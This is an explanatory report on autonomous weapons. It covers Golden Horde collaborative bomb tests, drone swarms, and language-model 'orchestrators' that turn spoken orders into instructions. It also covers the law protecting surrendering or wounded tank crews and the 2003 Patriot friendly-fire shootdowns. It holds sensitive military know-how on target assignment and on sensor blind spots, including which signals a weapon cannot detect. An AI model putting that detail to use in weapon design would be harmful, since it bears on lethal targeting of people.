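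The unbreakable rules seem to have worked, but they governed only where the software chose to send the bombs and couldn't make the bombs go there. The fail-safe location limited the damage, as intended, although in a war somebody would have to be sure that it was still empty. A single fault caused both bombs to fail, and the assignment formula ignores this kind of shared failure.

The second test, on 19 February 2021, went better. The laboratory's account, *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021), reports that four bombs identified a target that appeared during the flight, assigned themselves to several targets under the preset rules, and struck them in a coordinated sequence. The team had fixed the software fault and checked the correction in simulations that included the real hardware.

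On 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands in New Mexico. According to *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021), a ground station sent the group a new high-priority target in mid-flight, and the bombs acted on it. Two bombs attacked a single location together, and two more made a synchronised attack on two targets. The Air Force Research Laboratory did not report what the other two hit. The update shows that people can change a group's objective after launch, at least while the radio link works.

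The laboratory calls these weapons semi-autonomous because they follow preset rules and use only approved plays. Under the Department of Defense's definition, the label fits if planners had loaded the particular targets in advance. If they had loaded only types of target and an order of priority, the bombs were selecting targets themselves, however strict the rules. It is unclear from the laboratory's accounts which the planners did.

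Golden Horde is decent evidence that a few bombs can divide targets among themselves within limits people have set. It is much weaker evidence about reliability, because the series involved 12 bombs on test ranges and the developer reported the results. The laboratory cancelled planned flights with air-launched decoys and moved on to a simulation project called the Colosseum. It had already said it did not intend to put the technology into service on this type of bomb.

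### Lists of targets and areas to search

Drones can move together without being a swarm. Drone light shows usually rely on programmed routes and central control, whereas the drones in a military swarm have to share information and adapt to one another (DroneDJ, 2026). How much a military swarm decides depends on what people specify at the start.

In a test at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 8 January 2026, US troops launched four small drones at a column of inflatable tanks. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that one drone acted as leader and guided the other three to their targets. The narrator of a Pentagon video said that the leader would "identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets (*DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*, 2026). Auterion's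 account is more specific and probably more reliable. If it is right, the software only decided how to attack targets that a human had chosen.

Auterion's software worked in a similar way at an earlier exercise. *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* (Rozouvan) describes an operator who spotted four vehicles and designated them, after which the drones attacked independently. The company has demonstrated a swarm of at least 20 drones and says the design can support hundreds. One person can designate four vehicles with some care, but designating 200 would take far longer, and some would drive away in the meantime. Larger swarms therefore create pressure to give the software an objective broader than a list of targets.

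A broader instruction gives the group an area to search. In June 2026 American, Australian and British soldiers tested drone swarms on Salisbury Plain in England. A drone operator told the Australian Department of Defence (2026) that the drones would fly to a location and use "pretty simple" AI software to divide up the sector, and they picked out targets in woodland by themselves. People chose the location, and the software determined where each drone looked and what it reported as a target.

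A leader drone can also multiply the effect of a false match. If the leader mistakes a tractor for a tank and three followers act on that, one error uses up three warheads. Sharing the match could instead reduce errors if the followers had to confirm it with their own cameras from other angles, but this takes time and fails if they all make the same mistake.

### Orders in plain language

The Pentagon wants commanders to be able to state their intent and leave the detailed tasks to software. In January 2026 it launched a $100 million contest for an "orchestrator", a program that turns spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for a mixed fleet of drones, boats and ground vehicles. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan asks for "plain language that expresses desired effects,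 constraints, timing, and priorities". He also wants the human, as "the ethical decision maker", to always understand what the system is doing and why.

Several companies in a Pentagon competition for voice-controlled drone swarms proposed using large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* says that SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working together on the whole project, whose later phases include acquiring and engaging targets. Some defence officials wanted to limit generative AI to translation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic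 Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic also submitted a proposal.

Confining a model to translating orders is a sensible precaution, and it works well for an order such as "drone three, land". It is less of a safeguard when the order is vague, because the model then has to supply whatever the speaker left out.

Breaking Defense quotes one of the contest's sample orders, which tells a group to hold position, save its batteries and wait for further tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A human crew would understand this from training and that morning's briefing. The table compares the order with the six decisions behind any strike.

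| Decision | What the order settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stay put and save power | Whether the aim is to protect the group or to keep others behind the line |
| Target category | "A threat" | Any armed boat, any fast boat, or only one that has opened fire |
| Target profile | Nothing | Which sensor readings count as a threat |
| Area and time | Line Bravo | Whether the group may pursue, and when the order lapses |
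| Individual object | Nothing | Which boat to deal with if several cross |
| Moment of strike | Nothing | Whether a crossing permits an attack at all, or only a report |

The last row is the most worrying. Read literally, the order only sets when the group may stop waiting. Software that treats the crossing as permission to fire adds an authority that the commander did not give, but if it only reports the crossing, it may leave the group undefended when the commander meant the group to fire.

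Target values raise the same difficulty. A commander who says that the radar "matters most" has given a ranking, but the assignment formula needs a number. Values of 10 and 100 are both consistent with that statement, but the formula assigns the second weapon to a different target depending on which is used.

Designers can fill such gaps in advance with standing rules, for example that no crossing permits an attack unless the order includes the word "engage". The software can also ask the commander or guess from context. Asking is usually safest, but under the contest's guidance, as Breaking Defense describes it, the orchestrator must work when communications are intermittent. It must also show operators what contact they really have with the vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control". For example, a commander might expect the swarm to ask before attacking, unaware that the link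 has been down for five minutes.

Another approach is to show the commander the completed plan. Flaherty explains in *Swarm control* that Fury, an orchestrator made by Scout AI, builds a plan from a written prompt and submits it for approval. It then assigns tasks to each vehicle and adjusts the plan as the situation changes. In a demonstration covered by TechSpot, a large model divided the mission among smaller models on a ground vehicle and its drones, and one drone blew up an unarmed truck.

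Flaherty says that Fury keeps an operator in the loop for supervision, while TechSpot reports that the system carried out the strike without human intervention in real time. These can both be true if a person approved the plan and then only watched. The scope of that approval matters more. If the truck drives off and the software redirects the drones to its estimate of the truck's new location, the person has approved only the earlier plan. A system could require new approval for any change of target but not for changes of route, which would keep most of the flexibility.

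It is too early to say how well the contest's systems perform. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the programme had advanced by 19 November, but that the Pentagon will not publish the results until the challenge is complete.

### How well software interprets orders

Civilian research gives some idea of what can go wrong. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system that turns speech into orders in a fixed format, each giving one of 13 actions, the drone or team that should perform it, any details, and a confidence score. The system carries out an order if its score is above a certain level, asks for confirmation if the score is in a middle range, and asks the operator to repeat the order if the score is lower.

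With clear audio, the system identified the action correctly 91.5% of the time and the intended drone 75.4% of the time. It got both right 70.5% of the time with clear audio and 62.9% with background noise. It achieved these results with a step that corrects sound-alike errors, such as "drone too" for "drone two". Without that step, it got both right only about half the time, even with clear audio.

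The test was deliberately harsh. The researchers used synthetic voices with 11 accents, some of them hard even for people to understand, removed the drone's name from about 15% of orders, and used a small model that can run locally. A larger model and a good microphone would probably do much better, so the 70% figure is not a forecast of how a military system would perform.

Better audio would be less likely to fix one of the errors. The system confused "abort", which ends the mission and makes the drone return or land, with "suspend", which makes it hover and wait. An operator who shouts "stop what you are doing" could mean either. Confusing the two is a nuisance with a survey drone, but a loitering munition that has only paused may still resume its attack. Ameri and colleagues require confirmation of critical commands such as "abort", even when the system's confidence is high. That makes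 sense for a civilian drone, which might otherwise abandon its work by mistake. On a weapon, it would delay the command that most needs to be quick, so it would be better for the weapon to stop before asking for confirmation.

Some designers add a check between the language model and the machines. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) uses a model to turn an order into a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions for robots to follow. An ordinary program then checks the tree against a list of permitted actions. Such a list, like Golden Horde's plays, can block actions that nobody approved. Passing the check doesn't show that the plan is what the commander meant, because attacking the wrong truck uses the same permitted actions as attacking the right one.

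*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models that controlled a simulated drone swarm throughout each mission. Each model, including GPT 5.2, received missions in plain language, normally for ten drones, and attempted each one ten times from the same starting conditions. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the model and the mission. In one exercise, GPT 5.2 often flew the drones to the right places but failed to land and disarm them all, so it succeeded in only 20% of runs.

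The irrigation mission is closest to a targeting decision. The models had to collect readings from four sensors and switch on the water only if the average humidity was below a set threshold or the temperature was above one. GLM 4.7 made the correct decision in every run. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in 90% of runs but decided correctly in only 40%. GPT 5.2 tended to switch on the water when it shouldn't have, while DeepSeek V3.2 tended to leave it off when it was needed.

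These models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones would very likely score higher. The result is still useful because two capable models misapplied a clear numerical condition in opposite directions. A commander who moved the same order from one model to another could have got a different mistake. An exact condition for using force belongs in ordinary code, which applies it the same way every time, and the language model can interpret the rest of the order.

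### Unplanned group behaviour

Groups can also do things that nobody planned even if each weapon follows its instructions. If the two weapons in the first example, where the radar is worth 10 and the launcher 6, lose contact with each other, each chooses as if it were alone. Attacking the radar removes an expected value of 7 and attacking the launcher removes 4.2, so both attack the radar. This leaves an expected value of 6.9, compared with 4.8 if they had attacked different targets.

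The goal has not changed, although someone watching might conclude that the swarm had become fixated on radars. Each weapon is minimising the same quantity as before, with less information, and the weapons would split again if the link came back.

Iannoli and colleagues observed something similar. They instructed the models to keep the drones a safe distance apart, yet drones collided in the mission that required them to form a star. The researchers had deliberately sent drones to distant positions so that their paths were likely to cross. Crossing paths and poor coordination explain the collisions well enough, and nothing suggests that any model was trying to cause them.

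A single strange flight isn't enough to tell whether the weapons have learned a goal. To find out more, testers could restore the link, lower the radar's value or put an obstacle in the way. If the weapons kept converging on the radar through all these changes, and found new routes to it, a learned goal would become a more plausible explanation.

Unplanned behaviour can be as destructive as a new goal, but it is usually easier to fix. For example, a rule that keeps each drone 50 metres from its neighbours could push the outermost drones over the boundary of a crowded search area. Engineers can prevent this by giving the boundary priority over the spacing rule on every drone. A limit on the number of strikes is harder to enforce. If each of ten drones is allowed one strike, all ten could strike the same lorry, and a limit for the whole group works only if the drones can exchange data on what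 they have hit. Planners can avoid relying on this communication by assigning each drone its own area before launch, but this makes the group less flexible.

The ICRC lists swarms among the developments that could erode existing legal limits, and its requirement is that users assess every possible strike in advance. If a commander gives ten drones a fixed list of ten targets, there are 10 billion possible assignments, but the commander mostly has to check the ten targets, since a lawful target doesn't become unlawful because a different drone attacks it. The combinations matter where several warheads might land close to civilians, and a cap on the number of drones per target would deal with much of that problem. If the commander gives the swarm only an area and a general intention, there is no list of targets to check.

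## Danger to the crews of equipment under attack

A commander who approves an attack on ten tanks also approves an attack on the thirty or forty soldiers who normally crew them. A warhead that can penetrate armour usually kills or injures people behind it. Technicians work near a radar's antenna, sailors live inside their ship, and mechanics and medics gather around a vehicle that has broken down or been hit.

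It is hard to destroy equipment without hurting anyone. John Canning, an influential early participant in the American debate, suggested that autonomous weapons could attack the enemy's weapons instead of the people using them, for example by sawing up rifles with a diamond-tipped blade. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow replies that even a low-energy shot at a tank's gun could kill the crew, and that a hit on a warship's gun could put a hole in the ship.

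Most anti-materiel weapons have no information about who is inside the target. A munition that identifies tanks by their engine heat and outline gets much the same reading whether the tank has a full crew, an unconscious driver or nobody inside. A formula that assigns weapons to targets accounts for the crew only if an engineer adds a term for them.

There appear to be no published figures for how many crew members autonomous weapons have killed. Armies tend to count destroyed vehicles, and survivors usually can't tell whether a person or a program chose their tank as a target. The account of the test near Chasiv Yar omits how many of the dead soldiers were crew, and the better-documented attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia did not involve a crew. So it is unclear whether autonomous weapons kill more people per vehicle than guided missiles do.

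### When the law protects a crew

Soldiers in an enemy tank are lawful targets as long as they can fight. Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must spare soldiers who are *hors de combat*. Soldiers qualify if they are in the enemy's power, if they clearly express an intention to surrender, or if wounds, sickness or unconsciousness leave them unable to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. An unhurt crew that jumps out of a burning tank and runs for its own lines is therefore still a lawful target.

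The article also protects anyone who "should be recognized" as *hors de combat*, so an attacker can't avoid the rule by not looking. What an attacker should recognise depends on the information reasonably available. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Nathan Wood, 2025) compares infantry clearing a trench, who can see and hear the wounded, with pilots overhead, who usually can't and so are held to a lower legal standard.

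Two other rules mostly protect civilians. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and attackers must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. The text of these rules mentions civilians but not surrendered or wounded soldiers, so a crew standing beside its tank with raised hands depends mainly on Article 41 for protection.

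If a weapon then destroys the tank and kills the crew, its user could argue that the tank was the target and the deaths were incidental. That argument would be weak from a gunner who had seen the crew's raised hands, but stronger from someone who had launched an autonomous weapon an hour earlier and knew nothing about this crew.

The ICRC wants users to judge every possible strike in advance, taking into account reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and the strike. On this reading, a commander who sends weapons to hunt tanks along a collapsing front should expect some of the crews to be surrendering, and so has less excuse if the weapons attack them.

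### Three cases at the target

Sparrow explains that a tank crew typically signals surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle. A munition that senses heat and shape would still detect a hot tank. A camera and a trained network could in principle detect the reversed turret and the people, but only if engineers had trained the network on such images and written code to hold fire. Software trained only to recognise tanks would correctly identify the surrendering vehicle as a tank and attack it. Adding a rule to hold fire when the hatches are open wouldn't be enough, because crews also open them to make repairs or to cool down.

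Suppose a tank has been hit and the crew has left, except for the driver, who is unconscious inside. The driver is *hors de combat*, but an ordinary camera, heat sensor or radar seeker can't detect the driver through the armour. If the target profile is based on engine heat, the tank may stop matching it as the engine cools, which would spare the driver by accident. A pilot flying past wouldn't know about the driver either, but an operator watching through a drone's camera might notice other soldiers trying to pull someone out. Software designed to detect only tanks would not use that information.

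A second strike is especially dangerous because a damaged tank often keeps its shape, so another weapon may identify it as a target minutes later, while the crew is escaping and medics are arriving. Wood describes a similar problem with fighter aircraft that strafe one position repeatedly, since their pilots can hardly tell whether the first pass left wounded soldiers. A commander could program a group of weapons not to strike the same place twice within an hour, but the weapons would have to share data about their strikes, and a tank with minor damage might drive away.

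The third case is an air-defence radar that civilian contractors maintain. The radar is a military objective by nature, and the contractors' presence doesn't change that. They remain civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and it is debatable whether repairing a radar during an attack would count. The commander has to include their expected deaths when judging whether the attack is proportionate.

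The presence of a few contractors would probably not make an attack on an important radar unlawful, because civilians at a military site don't make it immune from attack. Wood gives the hypothetical example of a command centre that usually has five to ten civilians inside, and assumes that its military importance could justify up to 20 civilian deaths.

The Harpy detects a radar's transmissions, which show that the radar is working but not how many people are near it or who employs them. The commander therefore has to estimate the number of contractors before launch. If intelligence shows that they work only during the day, the commander can limit the search to nighttime. The duty to take feasible precautions might well require this if waiting would not sacrifice much military advantage.

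| Sensor | Crew surrendering beside a tank | Unconscious driver in an abandoned tank | Contractors at a working radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and shape | A hot tank | A tank that may be cooling | Perhaps a warm vehicle or generator |
| Radar-homing seeker | Nothing, unless the tank is transmitting | Nothing, unless the tank is transmitting | The radar's transmissions |
| Camera with a trained network | A tank, and possibly the signs of surrender | A tank, and possibly damage or rescuers | The radar and anyone in view, but not who is a civilian |

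### Whether a machine can recognise surrender

Sparrow assumes for the sake of argument that a weapon can distinguish a tank from a civilian vehicle, and asks whether it could also tell that the crew had surrendered. This is harder because the weapon must recognise what people are doing, and the signals vary between countries and types of unit. Governments disagree even about the white flag, which France and Belgium treat as a sign of surrender but the United States and Canada treat as a request to talk, according to the ICRC. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender ultimately means recognising an intention.

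A crew may also pretend to surrender in order to gain an advantage, which is a form of perfidy and against the law. If a weapon always spared tanks with reversed turrets, a crew could reverse its turret whenever a drone appeared and resume fighting when the drone left.

Crews that surrender sincerely also pose a problem, because a drone can't take prisoners. Sparrow notes that a crew that had surrendered to a machine could rightfully rejoin the fight if nobody came to collect it within a reasonable time. Armies might then start treating every surrender to a machine as a trick, which would be disastrous for crews that meant it.

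A weapon could be required to recognize surrender as reliably as soldiers actually do, negligence included, or as reliably as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check. A stricter standard would require near-perfect recognition, since soldiers who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked at all. Sparrow doesn't choose among these standards, but says that people who judge weapons by their results should accept the first. A weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do would save lives, even if it still killed some people who had surrendered.

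Wood replies that the law doesn't require anyone to read minds, because soldiers who want to surrender have to express it clearly. Wood says that machines can reliably recognise gestures such as laying down weapons and raising hands. Some systems already have this ability. Wood adds that ships can signal surrender by lowering their flags and aircraft by waggling their wings, though Sparrow thinks there is no widely agreed way for an aircraft to surrender in air combat.

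Wood is right that a weapon could respond to a clear signal of surrender without understanding what the crew was thinking. Computer vision has also improved greatly since Sparrow wrote in 2015. But this only helps crews if the weapon they face is built to look for the signal. A sensor that looks for heat and shape will detect a tank even if its crew members have their hands raised. Wood mainly discusses soldiers on foot and addresses vehicle crews in a footnote, which says that their surrender, and the wounded lying nearby, present challenges that are "not insurmountable".

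Wood also argues that the law regulates attacks, not weapons. A bomb can't recognise surrender, but that doesn't make every bombing unlawful. Commanders have to know what their weapon can't do and choose missions where the resulting risk is acceptable.

This is a persuasive reply to the claim that autonomous weapons are always unlawful. But if users only have to act on the information reasonably available to them, poor sensors may reduce what they have to recognise. Armies would then have little legal reason to add better ones. Elsewhere Wood sets a stricter condition, that attackers who can't recognise incapacitated enemies may attack only those who clearly aren't incapacitated. Few weapons that hunt for stationary tanks could meet that condition, and it is hard to reconcile with Wood's later view that armies may sometimes use very limited systems despite the risk.

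### Tight and long leashes

Sparrow says a weapon is on a "tight leash" if it chooses among a few targets that a person is already watching and reaches one of them quickly. The person can check for surrender just before launch. A ship might also surrender after an ordinary torpedo has been launched at it, because some torpedoes can run for up to 40 minutes at maximum range. Sparrow would call the ship's destruction in that case a tragedy but not a war crime.

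A weapon is on a "long leash" if it searches for a long time and attacks targets that nobody singled out. An example is an underwater drone that hunts every military ship in a wide area. Such a weapon may attack a crew that has surrendered, because crews have more time to surrender before it strikes and no person has checked whether they have. Sparrow adds that this risk does not grow in proportion to time, because captors eventually take prisoners away.

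Suppose 40 tanks are fighting in an area, and replacements keep that number constant. No crews have surrendered when the weapon is launched, but after that one crew surrenders every hour and waits beside its tank. The weapon can't recognise surrender and is equally likely to strike any tank.

| When the weapon strikes | Tanks with surrendered crews beside them | Chance of striking one |
|---|---|---|
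| After 1 hour | 1 | 2.4% |
| After 2 hours | 2 | 4.8% |
| After 10 hours, if captors collect each crew within 2 hours | 2 | 4.8% |
| After 10 hours, if nobody collects the crews | 10 | 20% |

If an operator instead locked a missile onto a tank that was still fighting, and the missile took one minute to arrive, the chance that the tank's crew would surrender in that minute would be about 1 in 2,400. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the risk depends on both how quickly captors arrive and how long the weapon searches. The surrender rate would probably be much lower far behind enemy lines, where crews seldom have anyone to surrender to.

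Sparrow suggests that attackers might owe each person whose life is at stake a duty to take precautions. If so, attackers don't fulfil their duty to the crew the weapon actually hits just by calculating before launch that few crews will have surrendered.

The law also forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Sparrow thinks long-leash weapons might break this rule if it requires attackers to preserve the opportunity to surrender, but probably not if it only forbids them to deny that opportunity deliberately. The ICRC raises a similar concern about large numbers of weapons that target people and can't recognise surrender. The concern seems to apply equally to a swarm that hunts tanks, if the crews can't signal surrender in a way the swarm can detect.

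Crews could signal surrender with a beacon, a radio transmitter that sends an agreed message. Sparrow considers this plausible for tanks, ships and aircraft, though not for every foot soldier or militia member. A weapon could detect a beacon much more easily than interpret a gesture. But a crew with a broken beacon could not surrender to the weapon unless it also recognised the traditional signals. Some crews would also abuse their beacons.

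Beacons would also shift responsibility onto the people under attack. In a 2019 policy note for Article 36, Maya Brehm warns that measures to make autonomous weapons safer can leave it to people in the danger zone to show that they aren't targets. This objection is serious if beacons are the only way to surrender, but weaker if crews can also surrender in other ways.

### The case for banning only weapons that target people

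Like the ICRC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association that Sparrow helped to found, proposed that states ban autonomous attacks on people but allow some on equipment. Systems that attack equipment would still have to wait for a human decision whenever there is time for one (ICRAC 2018).

The legal argument relies on the status of equipment being more stable than that of people. A tank will probably still be a military objective when the weapon detects it, but a person may have surrendered by then.

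*Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (ICRC, 2018) explains a separate argument, based on dignity, that it matters how someone is killed even if they are a lawful target. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations human rights expert, objected that people "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) objects to reducing people to data and using it to harm them. A soldier who could lawfully shoot an enemy may still decide not to, perhaps out of pity, but an autonomous weapon attacks when its sensor readings match its target profile.

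Supporters also point to earlier treaties. In 1997 most states agreed to ban landmines that a person sets off, but the treaty left anti-vehicle mines legal. States have also banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, but still allow lasers that damage equipment. The ICRC notes that such bans have not stopped armed forces from developing versions for use against equipment. Armed forces may therefore find a similar ban on autonomous weapons easier to accept.

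The mine treaty is good evidence that governments can base a rule on what triggers a weapon, but not that the lives of vehicle crews matter less. The ICRC says states banned anti-personnel mines because of their indiscriminate effects, and a civilian on foot is much more likely to set one off than to set off a mine that requires the weight of a vehicle.

### How such a ban leaves crews exposed

The legal argument works for a tank but not for its crew. The tank may remain a military objective from launch to impact while its driver passes out or its commander surrenders. A crew's status can change as quickly as that of soldiers on foot, and a weapon that detects only tanks won't register the change.

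The dignity argument is also hard to limit to soldiers on foot. If a crew dies because its tank matched a profile, nobody considered whether to attack those particular people either. Leaving them out of the calculation isn't obviously more respectful than treating them as targets, so it may not help defenders of the distinction to reply that the weapon reduces only the tank to data.

Some organisations that emphasise the distinction acknowledge this difficulty. The ICRC said in 2018 that ethical concerns might limit even anti-materiel weapons, depending on the danger to human life. A joint report with SIPRI, quoted in an ICRC position paper (2021), says that similar concerns could arise for "inhabited military targets" such as vehicles and aircraft. Brehm's note for Article 36 says that many objections to targeting people apply equally to anti-materiel weapons, though such weapons may be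 justifiable in limited circumstances that nobody has yet defined.

If the dignity argument protects tank crews, it may also seem to rule out artillery, since gunners often kill people they have never seen. Its supporters can answer that gunners at least choose the place and moment of the attack. This distinguishes artillery from an autonomous weapon that searches for hours, but less clearly from one that attacks a small, carefully chosen area within seconds of release.

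Attacks on equipment can also be hard to distinguish from attacks on people. Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles in rapid assaults. If soldiers attack on motorcycles, a weapon that targets motorcycles is nominally anti-materiel, but almost every successful strike will hit a rider.

Rifles are a harder case. Sparrow suggests that a weapon might identify soldiers by looking for a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A manufacturer could describe this as a weapon that targets rifles, and the ICRC generally counts enemy weapons as military objectives by nature. The ICRC's proposed ban covers systems "designed or used to attack humans directly", which should include such a weapon however the manufacturer describes it. The ban would not normally include a weapon that attacks tanks, even though the attacker knows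 people are probably inside.

A badly written ban could make crews less safe if manufacturers responded by removing software that detects people. Treaty drafters could avoid this by prohibiting the use of data about people to trigger a strike, while allowing its use to call one off. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban systems that use sensors "to target humans directly", which seems to allow a weapon that holds fire when its camera detects a crew surrendering.

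Armies may be reluctant to pay for drones that can recognize surrender, because this ability most directly saves enemy soldiers. It would also require training images of surrendering crews and more processing on drones that manufacturers are trying to keep cheap. But Sparrow points out that surrender saves lives on the winning side too. If crews learn that drones will attack them even if they surrender, they have less reason to stop firing at the soldiers who follow.

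## Danger to the weapon's own operators and friendly forces

The people closest to an autonomous weapon are usually those on its own side, who load it, repair it, and fly or drive through the area it covers. Most of the well-documented accidents involve air defences, because armed forces have used these systems in automatic firing modes for decades, often with many friendly aircraft nearby. The fullest evidence comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

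### The Tornado

Patriot has two modes, according to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). An operator has to approve each shot in semi-automatic mode but can only veto shots in automatic mode.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) reports that as the jet began its descent, the software of a Patriot missile battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's screen showed the supposed missile heading straight for the battery's crew. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both people in the Tornado.

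The software identified such missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria covered the many models available worldwide and were so broad that a jet descending towards a runway met them. The Royal Air Force's inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that if the crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

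A working identification signal would have saved the aircraft. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station sends a radio signal and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The Patriot battery sent the signal but received no reply. Ground staff had tested the Tornado's transponder before take-off, but the inquiry thought its power supply had probably failed later without triggering a cockpit warning.

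The battery could check Mode 4, an encrypted signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if the power failure stopped both signals, loading the codes would not have helped.

The software also treated the lack of a reply as a sign that the object was a missile, so the failed transponder contributed to the wrong classification and then seemed to confirm it when the crew checked. The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked a wider picture of nearby aircraft.

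The Ministry of Defence uses "autonomous" here to mean that the battery was working alone, not that software decided to fire. The ministry writes in its summary that the crew launched the missile. But Hawley thinks the Army's reliance on automatic mode contributed to both shootdowns. It is therefore unclear whether someone approved the shot at the Tornado or simply didn't veto it. The difference may have mattered little to a crew trained to react quickly and trust the system.

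DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found that the jet's failed transponder led Patriot to misidentify it, and that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the crew's training and flight routes that didn't take account of the Patriot batteries. The British account is more useful for preventing another accident, because some transponders will always fail and the other factors explain why this failure was fatal.

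### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before each shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This seemingly sensible safeguard contributed to the next accident.

On 2 April, a Patriot system registered a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries reported an incoming missile. If interference between the radars created the track, both reports could have come from the same fault, so the second may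 not have confirmed the first.

The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer wanted only to prepare to fire, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. Near its destination, the interceptor switched on its seeker, which found an F/A-18 flying back to its aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

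An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand, but Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. White's father told reporters that the missiles hit less than ten seconds after White saw them launch. If so, anyone who wanted to abort had only those few seconds to realise what was happening.

NBC News also quotes an official finding that soldiers violated the procedures for making launchers ready. Hawley says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both may be right, since the standby arrangement was at most ten days old and the crews probably had little practice with it. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) quotes a military spokeswoman who said no disciplinary action was warranted.

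The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This reduced the danger to friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. In Hawley's view, the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept.

### What the Defense Science Board found

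The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Over 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board was confident they had stopped eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile.

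Because flights far outnumbered Iraqi missiles, Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft look rare or alarming depending on what they are compared with. Two in 41,000 flights is about 1 in 20,000. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* instead compares them with the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, 2 of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of 9, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2%. The same base-rate effect applies to a weapon searching for tanks among lorries.

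The board also pointed out that coalition forces had about 60 Patriot units, whose radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very unlikely failure could therefore be expected eventually.

The board identified three main shortfalls. Mode 4 identification had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share information reliably, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended fixing the identification system, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, sharing data better and giving operators more control.

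Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing found electronic means of positively identifying aircraft had shown "low reliability".

Hawley is less optimistic about relying on operators, whose work an American general described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that an automated system becomes fully automatic in practice when its crew is inadequately trained. *Machine Failing* adds that even experienced operators would have had little time or information for overruling Patriot's classifications. Giving operators more control would probably help most if they also had better information, for example from a working link to other radars.

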